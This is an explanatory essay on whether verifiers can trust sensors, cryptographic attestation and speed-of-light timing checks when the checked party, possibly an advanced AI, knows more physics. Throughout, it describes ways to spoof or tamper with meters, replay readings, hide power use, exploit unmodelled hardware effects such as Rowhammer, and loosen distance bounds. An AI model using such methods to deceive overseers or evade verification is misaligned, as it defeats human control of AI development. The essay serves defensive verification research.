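# Whether physical measurements can be trusted when the party being checked understands physics better than the checker

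## The measurement chain and the two positions

Verification means finding out whether a party to an agreement keeps its promises. In arms control, and in newer proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), many of those promises concern physical things, such as keeping a reactor shut down or a hall of computers idle. The party doing the checking, the verifier, depends on instruments to test the claims of the other party, the prover. For example, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on tamper-proof cameras and on measurements of power, heat and network traffic at data centers. Usually both sides know roughly the same physics. Verification is harder when the prover is a "superior physicist", meaning that it understands physics and engineering much better than the verifier does. Such a prover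 could be an advanced AI system or a state with a secret laboratory, and it is not obvious how far the verifier could trust any instrument used to check it.

### A meter on a sealed room

In a simple example, a sealed room contains a rack of eight AI chips that an agreement requires to stay off. The prover, which owns the building, claims the rack is off. One power cable enters through the wall. The verifier has clamped a meter around the cable's live wire, and once a minute the meter sends a signed number to the verifier's office in another country. The number is zero, so the verifier believes the rack is off.

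The measurement chain is everything between the rack and that belief: phenomenon, signal, sensor, clock, electronics, record and interpretation. Metrologists, the specialists in measurement, have a similar but narrower term in their official vocabulary. JCGM's entry *3.10 measuring chain* covers only the path from the sensor to the output, such as from a microphone through an amplifier to a voltmeter. A verifier also has to worry about what happens in front of the sensor and what people conclude from the output. Most of the attacks are either spoofing, which means feeding a false signal to a working sensor, or tampering, which means altering the sensor, its electronics or its record.

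The phenomenon is the rack's use of electricity, which the prover can hide without spoofing or tampering. A second cable under the floor, or a battery in the room, would run the rack while the meter on the first cable correctly showed zero watts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts a data center with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Eight chips then need about 10 kilowatts, so a 60-kilowatt-hour battery, about the size of one in an ordinary electric car, would run them for six hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore suggests inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and checking the meter against the cooling equipment and heat emissions. Concealment is even easier when the verifier watches only the grid from outside. *How to Catch a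 GPU* (2026) calls it relatively straightforward at any scale, since an operator can generate its own power.

The signal is whatever carries information about the phenomenon to the sensor, in this case the magnetic field around the live wire. A simple way to spoof it would be to run a second wire through the clamp, carrying an equal current in the opposite direction. The two fields would cancel, and the meter would read zero even though it was working correctly.

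A transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into a voltage, responds to whatever reaches it. *Sensor Security* (2022) calls transducers naive because they cannot distinguish legitimate inputs from malicious ones. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic survey of sensor weaknesses, describes the same problem in terms of mappings. Every sensor has an intended mapping from a physical quantity to a number, and unintended ones through which some other stimulus produces an equally plausible number. For instance, a microphone will turn ultrasound or a modulated laser beam into a voice recording. Most of the attacks in the survey need no physical access to the sensor. Tampering, in which the prover swaps the clamp for a look-alike or weakens its response, does require access. Calibration is little help against tampering. JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability*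 requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations back to a reference. This protects against honest error up to the last calibration, but not against anything the prover does to the meter afterwards.

The clock records when the meter took each reading. A prover may be able to set the clock forward by broadcasting a false time signal (spoofing) or altering the clock's circuit (tampering). If so, it can collect genuine readings of zero on an idle night, stamped with the next afternoon's time, and submit them that afternoon while the rack runs. A verifier can block this particular attack by sending an unpredictable number with each request and requiring the meter to sign it together with the reading.

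The electronics then amplify the weak voltage from the transducer, filter it and turn it into digits. Xiao and colleagues explain that wires can act as antennas, so a radio signal can enter after the transducer and be added to the measurement. This still counts as spoofing, because the device itself is unchanged. Changing the firmware to round every current below some level down to zero would be tampering.

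The record is the signed number. Any spoofed value is already in the record by this stage, so the only attack left to the prover is forgery. A prover that extracts the meter's signing key can sign any number. In a related scheme, in which AI chips would attest to their own location, Scher and Thiergart treat protecting the chip's private key as the main security issue.

Interpretation is the last link in the chain and the easiest to overlook. Philosophers of measurement distinguish an instrument's indications from measurement outcomes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. An indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on its display, while an outcome is a claim about the object being measured. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires assumptions about the object, the instrument, the environment and the calibration, and the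 same indications can support different outcomes under different models of the measurement process. In the sealed room, the indication is "0". To conclude that the rack is off, the verifier must also assume that the room has only one cable, that nothing inside stores energy, and that no field except the wire's own reaches the clamp. If one of these assumptions is false and only the prover knows it, the verifier's own inference will mislead it.

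### A true record and a true fact

Cryptography does not close these gaps. The meter signs the number with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the digital signature. A successful check shows that a holder of the private key signed this number and that nobody has changed it since. The check uses only the number, the signature and the public key, so it cannot show whether the number is accurate for the rack.

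A mathematical proof cannot establish that the measurements supplied to it are true. Ootani (2026), in *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs*, analyses a system in which a phone user proves that they are within some radius of a target without revealing exactly where. The system uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true and discloses nothing else. But the statement concerns the coordinates that the phone supplied. A user with a GPS simulator can supply the coordinates of a place they have never visited, and the proof will still be cryptographically valid. Ootani therefore distinguishes whether the coordinates match the phone's real position ("sensor truth"), whether the proof belongs to the case at hand, and whether someone is replaying an old proof. Cryptography can answer only the last two questions.

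A true record is a number that the meter produced at the stated time and that nobody has altered. It can differ from the true fact, which is the state of the room. Signatures and proofs protect the record only once the number exists, but the hidden cable, the cancelled field and the stray radio signal all interfere with the measurement before then. If the meter wrongly reads zero, a signature makes the wrong reading more convincing.

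### Three grades of superiority

The danger from a party that understands physics better than its checker depends on the kind of advantage it has. Writers on the subject often confuse three different kinds.

The mildest grade is better engineering within known physics. Such a prover knows only effects that the verifier has heard of, but it builds quieter generators and finer tools for extracting keys from chips, and it can put more labour into each job. The labour alone may matter a great deal. Scher and Thiergart cite a security study whose most dangerous attacker commands roughly 1,000 people for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that a top-priority state operation in a world of expert-level AI might look more like 100,000 AI systems at or above the level of human experts.

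A prover that knows of unnoticed effects of known laws poses a more awkward problem, because its advantage lies within a theory the verifier believes it has mastered. The University of Twente's *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters* describes an accidental example in a Dutch house with no solar panels or other generator, where pond pumps drew about 250 watts continuously. After someone installed a remote-controlled switch behind the television, the smart meter showed the house feeding up to 430 watts into the grid while the television was on. The error therefore reached about 680 watts, plus whatever the television drew. The meter dated from 2017 and complied with a 2014 standard for immunity to conducted disturbances.

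The switch contained a dimmer. Together with the television's power supply, it drew current in extreme peaks, which interfered with the meter. The researchers recreated the setup in their laboratory with 24 meters representative of those in Dutch homes and confirmed the effect in some of them. Depending on the dimmer's setting, the affected meters showed either apparent generation or far too much consumption. The same university had already tested nine older meters, and Euronews (2017) reported that five of them read much too high, some by 582 percent, while two read around 30 percent too low.

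Nobody in that house was cheating, and the physics involved is ordinary electromagnetism. Still, a prover that understood the effect in advance could make certain meters read low. The case is weaker evidence than it may look, since household meters are cheap and their designers did not have a hostile laboratory in mind. It does show that a meter can comply with a standard and still be wrong by hundreds of watts.

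The last grade is knowing physical laws that the verifier does not know. The entry *strong uncontainability* in the wiki of the forum LessWrong defines such an agent as one whose strategies an observer would not expect to work even after seeing them in full. For example, a tenth-century reader of an air conditioner's blueprint would not expect the machine to cool a house. Inspecting the prover's equipment would not help a verifier in that position, who could look straight at the working part and not recognize its significance.

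### The two positions

Against all three grades, some checks draw on laws of nature. A physical anchor is a check whose reliability should follow from such a law and not from the prover's limited skill or means. Four laws do most of the work:

- Signals do not outrun light, so a device that answers a query within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away.
- Energy is conserved, so a running machine must take its energy from somewhere and pass it on to somewhere.
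- Erasing information releases heat, at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature (the Landauer limit).
- Measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it, an effect that helps to expose eavesdroppers and that belongs to the physics behind Artur Ekert and Renato Renner's claim that people can keep secrets even with devices they do not trust.

The best-known statement of confidence in such laws comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems*, argues that no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem or carry out an action that a proof has ruled out. They propose controlling dangerous equipment, from DNA synthesizers to AI chips, with hardware that checks a proof of compliance before it acts. They say forbidden code could no more run on that hardware than a perpetual motion machine could run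 in our universe. In a talk the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described the goal as harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics". In the discussion under *provably safe ai*, a review of the paper, Omohundro wrote that mathematical proof and the laws of physics are the only absolute guarantees we have.

People who hold the opposing position have different doubts. Some doubt that we know the true laws of physics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), says that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. The wiki entry on strong uncontainability casts doubt on the idea that ours is the first generation to know the true laws. It also lists the reply that some domains are understood well enough to limit what any agent can do; for example, no amount of intelligence should turn lead into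 gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. Scher and Thiergart are more worried about the pace of technology. They think it is likely futile to design verification methods now that would hold up against superintelligent AI.

However, the most useful objection came from Omohundro himself, ten years before the paper with Tegmark. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, favours formal proof but warns that theorems are only as good as their models. A system with a motive to break its constraints would look for states in which the model misdescribes physical reality, and exploit the difference. For example, it might push a device out of thermodynamic equilibrium so that errors no longer follow the probabilities its designers assumed. Cryptographers already know this kind of attack. Omohundro cites one in which a virtual machine extracted a decryption key from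 another, nominally separate one through the processor instruction cache they shared.

The two positions are closer than they sound, and the form of the guarantee shows where they part. Every guarantee from a physical anchor has this form: if these laws hold, and if the apparatus matches its specification, then the reading is true. Omohundro also pointed out in 2013 that physical systems, unlike purely digital ones, permit only probabilistic constraints, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the best of machines. So the guarantee is really a bound:

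P(false reading) ≤ P(the laws fail) + P(the apparatus departs from its specification) + P(error although both conditions hold)

As an illustration with invented numbers, if the chance that the relevant law fails is one in a billion and the chance that the prover has tampered with the meter is one in twenty, the bound is no better than one in twenty. More confidence in energy conservation would not improve it.

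Only a prover who knows physical laws that the checker doesn't can attack the first term. A prover can attack the second through better engineering or, less visibly, through effects the checker hasn't noticed. The Dutch meter met its standard but still misread, because the standard did not rule out every way ordinary electromagnetism can affect a meter. "Matches its specification" therefore has to mean both that the device is what the drawings show and that the drawings and the model behind them leave out nothing that could change the reading.

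Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to have established this. Their list of open problems includes a rigorous formalism for hardware, with bounds on the error introduced when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. It also includes proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack, and "provably valid sensors", where they concede that someone might hack a single video camera and alter its stream. Their comparison with perpetual motion is too generous because a secure chip or a trustworthy meter works only if the physical device matches the one described in the proof, whereas a perpetual motion machine fails whoever builds it and wherever it stands. To check this match, the verifier has to examine the device with instruments that have their own measurement chains.

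## What a better physicist could know that the verifier does not

A prover that understands physics better than the verifier might know a law of nature that the verifier has not discovered, or an effect of a known law that the verifier has not noticed. Physicists have tested ordinary matter so thoroughly that an unknown law is unlikely to have much effect on an ordinary sensor, but engineers keep finding previously unnoticed effects of known laws in devices already on sale.

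### The argument from the air conditioner

An opponent can be unpredictable without knowing anything secret. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play at least as well as it did. But a player who loses to it knows the rules, and can usually see afterwards why its moves worked.

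Strong uncontainability is worse for the observer, because the agent relies on facts that the observer lacks. A medieval householder could understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces. The same person could not understand an air conditioner's blueprint, but only because they would lack background facts, such as how pressure affects the temperature of a gas and that electricity can drive a compressor.

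The argument that today's verifier is in the householder's position is an induction from history. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, so accumulated knowledge alone created the gap between them. Physicists have since revised their basic account of matter several times, mostly without foreseeing the change. Unless we are the first generation to have the true laws, a mind with more advanced physics should have methods that we would not recognize.

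A better physicist might know a way to interfere with a sensor that the verifier has not guarded against. In 1890, a verifier might have wrapped a photographic plate in black paper, sealed the packet and left it in a room, believing that only light could fog the plate. Six years later, Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts fog a plate through the paper. A prover who knew this in 1890 could have spoiled the evidence without touching the seal, and an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a lump of mineral on the shelf.

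How far the induction reaches depends on the domain. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. Arbital adds that this holds only if the player cannot act outside the game, for example by using its own transistors as a radio and hiring someone to attack its opponent. Such actions are a concern because every game runs on hardware that is part of a world much richer than the game.

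Chemistry is far more complex than tic-tac-toe, but chemists have measured its rules precisely and know why they hold, so nobody expects a clever recipe to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. Reagents rearrange the electrons around a nucleus, which takes a few electron volts per atom, whereas removing protons takes millions of electron volts.

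A weaker reply to the induction uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a large and old universe shows no sign of visitors. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, distant civilizations could have reached us more easily, so their absence is evidence against such physics, though only slight evidence because those civilizations may not exist. Most of the new physics a prover would want is useless for travel, and the absence of visitors is no evidence against it.

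There may also be limits that no amount of knowledge can remove. Heninger and Johnson, in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, point to chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty grows exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. Commenters on the post replied that an agent need not predict a system it can steer, much as a good pinball player keeps the ball where it is controllable. Others answered that steering requires continual correction. Both points seem right, which suggests that a prover would struggle to fake next month's turbulence in advance but might do much better if it controls the room and can keep making adjustments.

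### How much physics is left to discover

The physicist Sean Carroll believes that the induction fails for one large region of physics. He made the claim for a general audience in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010) and gives the full argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021).

Effective field theory is a way of writing quantum theories so that they hold only up to a stated energy per particle, the cutoff Λ. Physics above the cutoff might include unknown heavy particles or a breakdown of space and time at tiny distances. At low energies, that physics only shifts the values of constants that experimenters measure anyway and adds terms to the equations. These terms shrink as powers of E/Λ, where E is the energy of the particles involved.

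The effective theory for our surroundings is the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Colliders have tested particle collisions up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electron volts, and fusing deuterium with tritium releases 1.8 × 10⁷ electron volts. Carroll generously sets the boundary of everyday life at 10⁹ electron volts, about a hundredth of the highest energy tested. Suppose a correction to the theory shrinks as the square of E/Λ, where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the top of the tested range. At 10 electron volts, a typical chemical energy, the correction would be about (10/10¹¹)², or one part in 10²⁰.

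Besides unknown behaviour of known particles, a better physicist could know of particles that the verifier does not, but a property called crossing symmetry limits this possibility. If a new particle can push an electron, colliding an electron with its antiparticle can create the new particle, so colliders have already searched for it. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured how quickly the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of light particle it can decay into. The result corresponds to 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino, compared with the three already known. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electron volts interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom. Heavier particles could exist, but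 astronomical limits on dark matter allow at most about three per litre at a mass of 10¹¹ electron volts, and fewer if they are heavier still.

A very light particle could escape the colliders and still produce a force over visible distances. Physicists usually describe such a "fifth force" by adding a term to the gravitational energy of two masses:

V(r) = −(G m₁m₂ / r) × (1 + α e^(−r/λ))

Here α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ is the range beyond which it fades. Experimenters look for the force by comparing the attraction between objects at different distances. *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (Lee, Adelberger and colleagues, 2020) used a torsion balance, which twists in response to tiny forces, with masses as little as 52 micrometres apart. Newton's law fitted the data very well. Limits for other ranges come from Carroll and from a review, *Dark Matter*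 (2024).

| Range of the new force | Greatest strength still allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 km | 10⁻¹⁰ of gravity | *Dark Matter* |
| 1 mm to 10 m | About a thousandth of gravity | *Dark Matter*, Carroll |
| 38.6 micrometres | Equal to gravity | Lee and colleagues |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism | Carroll |
| Size of an atom | 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism | Carroll |

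The limits are much looser at short range, where *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (2026) still describes the precision as poor, because stray electromagnetic forces between small objects mask anything weaker. Carroll argues that a force hidden from a dedicated experiment by stray electromagnetism will not move anything in daily life either. This argument is weaker for an instrument carefully built to remove electromagnetic noise, but it holds comfortably for a commercial meter. The clamp meter on the sealed room sits about a centimetre from its wire, and at that range any new force between the two must be under a thousandth of their gravitational attraction, which is itself far too weak for the meter to register.

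The argument excludes only an undiscovered particle or force that noticeably affects ordinary matter at energies below 10⁹ electron volts per particle. Carroll does not claim that physics is nearly finished, that anyone understands dark matter, or that knowing the particles is enough to predict what complicated arrangements of them will do. He also does not call the argument a proof. It assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and a form of locality, meaning that widely separated events do not influence each other's outcomes.

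One loophole Carroll lists is that a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles would not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little motivation to. Another is that quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern instead of being random. This second possibility matters more to a verifier, who may use quantum devices to generate unpredictable challenges. Cryptographers have studied "post-quantum" eavesdroppers whose powers exceed what quantum theory allows.

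One objection is that people have felt this confident before. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests that the ancient Greeks probably believed they understood everyday physics, and that physicists after Newton did too. Carroll answers that an effective field theory specifies in advance where it could fail, whereas Newton's law of gravity did not. Newton's law could have broken down for strong gravity, as it did, but it could equally have broken down for very weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and only experiments could tell.

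This is a good answer, but the induction still applies to the principles behind it. A sceptic can still ask whether quantum mechanics or locality will survive the next revision. However, these principles have been tested to great accuracy, and they would have to fail at low energies, where experimenters have tested them most. By contrast, the radiation that fogged Becquerel's plates carries around a million times the energy of a chemical bond, a range that physicists in 1890 had never explored.

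### New laws and old readings

Even a revolution in physics would have to agree with the measurements people have already made. General relativity replaced Newton's theory, but its corrections at the Earth's surface are of the order of GM/(Rc²), about seven parts in ten billion, so a verifier who weighs trucks can still use Newton's theory.

Relativistic corrections matter to a verifier with a precise enough clock. Because of relativity, clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, and light travels about 11 kilometres in that time. A party that understood this could exploit one that didn't, if their agreement relied on comparing satellite time with ground time. Small unknown effects can more easily spoil a more precise check, so a wide tolerance is an easy defence against new physics. A check that fails only when a reading is wrong by half will still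 work despite nearly any correction that earlier experimenters could have missed.

A verifier can rely on an old law that still holds and reach a false conclusion. Energy conservation survived the discovery of nuclear energy. But a verifier in 1890 who counted a ship's coal deliveries, and concluded that it could not have steamed for a year without refuelling, would have been wrong about a ship with a reactor, because the verifier's list of energy sources was incomplete. Carroll's argument makes another omission of that size unlikely. He could find no discovery in fundamental physics since the pion, in 1947, that anyone has used in technology. The particles that remain to be found either need multi-billion-dollar accelerators and decay almost at once, or interact with matter too weakly to be useful. Better reasoning alone would not get a prover past this, because it would still need the accelerator.

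### Known laws, unnoticed effects

None of this protects a verifier from effects that follow from the Core Theory but that nobody has derived. Carroll explicitly leaves open how complicated arrangements of matter behave, and every sensor is such an arrangement. The clearest demonstration of such effects comes from a search procedure with no physics built into it.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, set out to evolve an electronic circuit by trial and error (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). He used a reconfigurable chip, whose many small logic cells take their functions and connections from software, and restricted the search to a 10-by-10 corner of cells. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson supplied none,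 and each cell reacts about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

The program began with 50 random configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, measured how well it separated the tones, and bred the next generation from the better ones with small random changes. After about 4,100 generations, it had a configuration that worked perfectly. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, attribute the circuit's ability to measure time to a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.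 A designer reading the logic diagram would not have predicted this behaviour, even though it involves no new physics.

When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, although people often retell the story as if it worked only on one exact patch of silicon. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect at the new location, and a further 100 generations restored full performance. Exploiting an unnoticed effect need not be fragile, so a verifier can't count on small differences between meters to defeat an attack.

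Bird and Layzell report that when Layzell tried to evolve oscillators from ten transistors, half of his 20 runs succeeded. Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating properly, because they picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board acting as the aerial. To foresee this problem, one would have had to think of the circuit board as a radio. In other runs, a circuit worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, and some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. One successful circuit failed to oscillate in simulation, although the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

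The failed simulation is the worrying part for a verifier. Proofs and simulations cover the effects that somebody put into the model, whereas a search on real hardware can use any effect the hardware has. A prover could buy a few copies of the verifier's meter and run the same kind of search for an input that makes it read low.

Rowhammer, a flaw in computer memory, shows that large companies can also miss such effects, even when they have strong reasons to look for them. DRAM, a common type of memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the machine must recharge each row of cells many times a second. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) found in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly opening one row makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. A program that repeatedly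 reads its own data can therefore corrupt data it has no permission to access.

"Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them" reports inducing errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers, including every tested module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 accesses to a row of memory could cause an error, and these take a fraction of the 64 milliseconds between refreshes. The manufacturers knew the relevant physics and had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that neighbouring cells can disturb each other. They screened their products for this fault but still shipped vulnerable chips.

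The chips that run AI have the same weakness. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such errors on a separate graphics processor, an Nvidia A6000, flipping eight bits across four banks of memory. A single well-placed flip cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points in their tests. They had switched off error correction, and Nvidia recommended switching it on as the main defence.

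The defence lasted about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) induced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia card with error correction off. On the A6000, this was about 7,000 times more than in 2025; their headline figure of 23,500 times compares different cards. With error correction on, they caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour and showed that an attacker could still take over the system. An agreement that relied on these processors to keep an accurate record of their own work would have looked considerably safer in 2025 than it does now, although the underlying physics is the same.

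Known faults are a poor basis for estimating how likely an apparatus is to depart from its specification, because they include only the faults that somebody found and published. A laboratory working for the prover would publish nothing.

### Limits that fell while the law stood

Physical limits can mislead in a similar way, because a limit is a law combined with assumptions about how people will use it. In 1873 Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about

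d = λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light and a very good lens, d is about 180 nanometres. Physicists treated this as a barrier for more than a century.

The formula assumes that neighbouring points shine at the same time, so that their blurred images overlap. In 2006 Eric Betzig and others avoided the overlap by using fluorescent molecules that they could switch on a few at a time. Each molecule still appears as a blur, but its centre is easy to find with no others glowing nearby. The error in the centre's position is roughly the width of the blur divided by the square root of the number of photons collected. For a blur of 100 nanometres and 400 photons, the error is about 5 nanometres. Repeating this for thousands of molecules builds up an image far sharper than Abbe's limit, even though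 the light still diffracts as he described.

Gravitational-wave detectors got past a limit that comes from quantum mechanics. LIGO, the American observatory, sends laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and looks for tiny changes in their relative length. Even with the laser perfectly steady, quantum fluctuations enter through the port where the detector looks for its signal. These fluctuations have two components, and in suitable units the uncertainty principle requires that

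ΔX₁ × ΔX₂ ≥ 1/4

The uncertainty principle limits only the product of the noise in the two components, so the 1/2 that each has in ordinary empty space is not a minimum, though it looks like one. Physicists can prepare "squeezed" light with less noise in the component that matters at a given frequency and more in the other, then feed it into the port. LIGO now does this in a way that lowers quantum noise across its whole detection band.

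Any physical anchor raises the same question of which assumptions must hold for the law to limit this prover. These assumptions are often about the setting rather than the physics. For instance, a state can weaken the seismic waves from a nuclear test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which violates no law of mechanics.

### Machines that search for designs

AI makes it easier to look for neglected assumptions. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for designs that improve on LIGO. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million possible layouts, far too many for people to examine, so they built a simulated grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers with hundreds of adjustable settings. Adjusting the right settings makes parts of the grid disappear, so a single grid can represent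 a vast number of detectors, including LIGO's.

Their program adjusted the settings to raise the simulated sensitivity, within realistic limits on laser power and mirror quality. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, the planned next-generation LIGO detector, even after the researchers optimized Voyager's settings for each comparison. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. It could observe up to 68.7 times as many events, because a detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers almost 70 times the volume.

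Most of the designs the researchers examined shared a layout that human designers had not used, in which two lasers feed the arms from the side instead of one laser feeding both arms through a beam splitter. The researchers later worked out why several of the designs perform so well. This is some evidence against strong uncontainability, since experts with the full plans and a simulator could understand those designs. But they also had a cooperative machine and as much time as they wanted, and a verifier would probably have neither.

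These are simulated instruments, and the program worked entirely within known physics, so its success is no evidence that AI can discover a new law. It does show that machines can outdo leading human experts at designing instruments under known laws. The program is an optimizer from 2023, so AI today can do at least this much in physics. Designing instruments is also the ability a dishonest prover would need most, because searching for a detector that responds more strongly to a faint signal is mathematically much the same task as searching for a disturbance to which a given meter responds wrongly. The verifier can also search for such disturbances before choosing the meter, but if the prover's AI is better or has more computing power, the verifier's failure to find a flaw is only modest evidence that the prover will not find one.

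## Timing checks based on the speed of light

The simplest physical check relies on the rule that no signal travels faster than light. The verifier sends a question, times the answer and calculates the maximum distance to the answering device. Practical attacks target the clock, the electronics or the verifier's assumptions about who is answering, rather than the rule itself.

### Distance bounding

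Stefan Brands and David Chaum worked out the standard method, called distance bounding, in 1993. The prover's device holds a secret key, and the exchange runs as follows:

1. The device picks a string of random bits and commits to it, meaning that it sends the verifier a sealed version that it cannot change later.
2. The verifier sends one random bit, the challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The device compares the challenge with the next bit of its own string and immediately replies 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The verifier stops the clock.
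4. The two repeat the timed exchange many times with fresh bits.
5. The device opens its commitment and signs the whole exchange with its key, and the verifier checks that every reply fits.

The challenge has to be unpredictable, or a distant device could send its answer before the question arrived. A device that guesses is right half the time, so its chance of surviving 30 rounds is about one in a billion. If t is the measured round trip, t_processing is the time the verifier allows the device for producing a reply, and c is the speed of light in a vacuum, then the distance d satisfies

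d ≤ c (t − t_processing) / 2

If a reply arrives after one millisecond and none of that time is allowed for processing, the responder is at most 150 kilometres away. A clock error of one nanosecond changes that limit by 15 centimetres. *An RFID distance bounding protocol*, by Hancke and Kuhn, describes the exchange as showing that whoever holds the secret is within a given radius, provided that information cannot travel faster than light. Sound would not work, because an attacker could relay an ultrasonic pulse by radio, which is nearly a million times faster, and so appear much closer.

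### What a faster prover gains

A prover can exploit the allowance for processing time by building a device that replies faster than the verifier expects. Suppose the verifier assumes that devices of this kind need a microsecond to reply, and subtracts a microsecond from the round trip. If the prover builds one that needs only a nanosecond, it has 999 nanoseconds to spare. Light can travel about 150 metres and back in that time, so the device can be about 150 metres farther away than the bound allows. May (2026), in *Entanglement cost in non-local quantum computation*, gives the general rule that if an honest device takes time T and a cheater's takes T′, the check is only precise to within c(T − T′)/2.

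A cautious verifier can set the allowance for processing time to zero. A faster prover then gains nothing, because processing time cannot be negative. However, the bound on location becomes looser. If an honest device takes a microsecond to process the signal, the verifier can only place it within a circle whose radius is 150 metres larger than necessary. This matters a great deal if the verifier wants to know which building the device is in, but hardly at all if it only needs to know the country.

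The verifier should be equally cautious about which speed to assume. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a verifier who knows that the prover's link is a fibre might conclude from a one-millisecond round trip that the prover is within 100 kilometres. But a prover could secretly replace the link with radio, or with hollow-core fibre, in which light travels mostly through air, and be almost 150 kilometres away. Because the prover may control the equipment, the verifier should calculate the bound from the vacuum speed, which the laws of physics prevent any signal from exceeding.

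The verifier also needs a good clock and a source of random bits, but it can keep both in its own building, and only the key has to be with the prover. This is an advantage over the meter on the sealed room, which is on the prover's premises.

A timing check can set only an upper limit on a device's distance. The device can appear farther away by delaying its answer, but it can appear nearer only by answering before it receives the question. A verifier in a given city can therefore establish that the device is within 500 kilometres, but not that it is at least 500 kilometres away.

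The bound also applies only to the device that sent the answer. If a box in the sealed room replies within a few nanoseconds, the verifier knows that the box is close by, but not whether the eight chips that should be beside it are there or running. The box's position is evidence about a chip only if the two are physically linked, for instance by building the key into the chip so that nobody can remove it.

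### Locating AI chips

American export rules bar the most advanced AI chips from China, but smugglers evade them through shell companies and shipments via other countries. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exported chips report their location. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill, which would have the Commerce Department set up location checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

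The bill as introduced did not prescribe a method. *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;*, an explainer on the Greek news site Liberal.gr, describes the one that some experts favor. Servers at known sites, called landmarks, would send signals to a chip and time its replies to calculate how far away it could be at most. GPS would be a poor substitute because people can fake its signals, and the signals often fail to get through data center walls.

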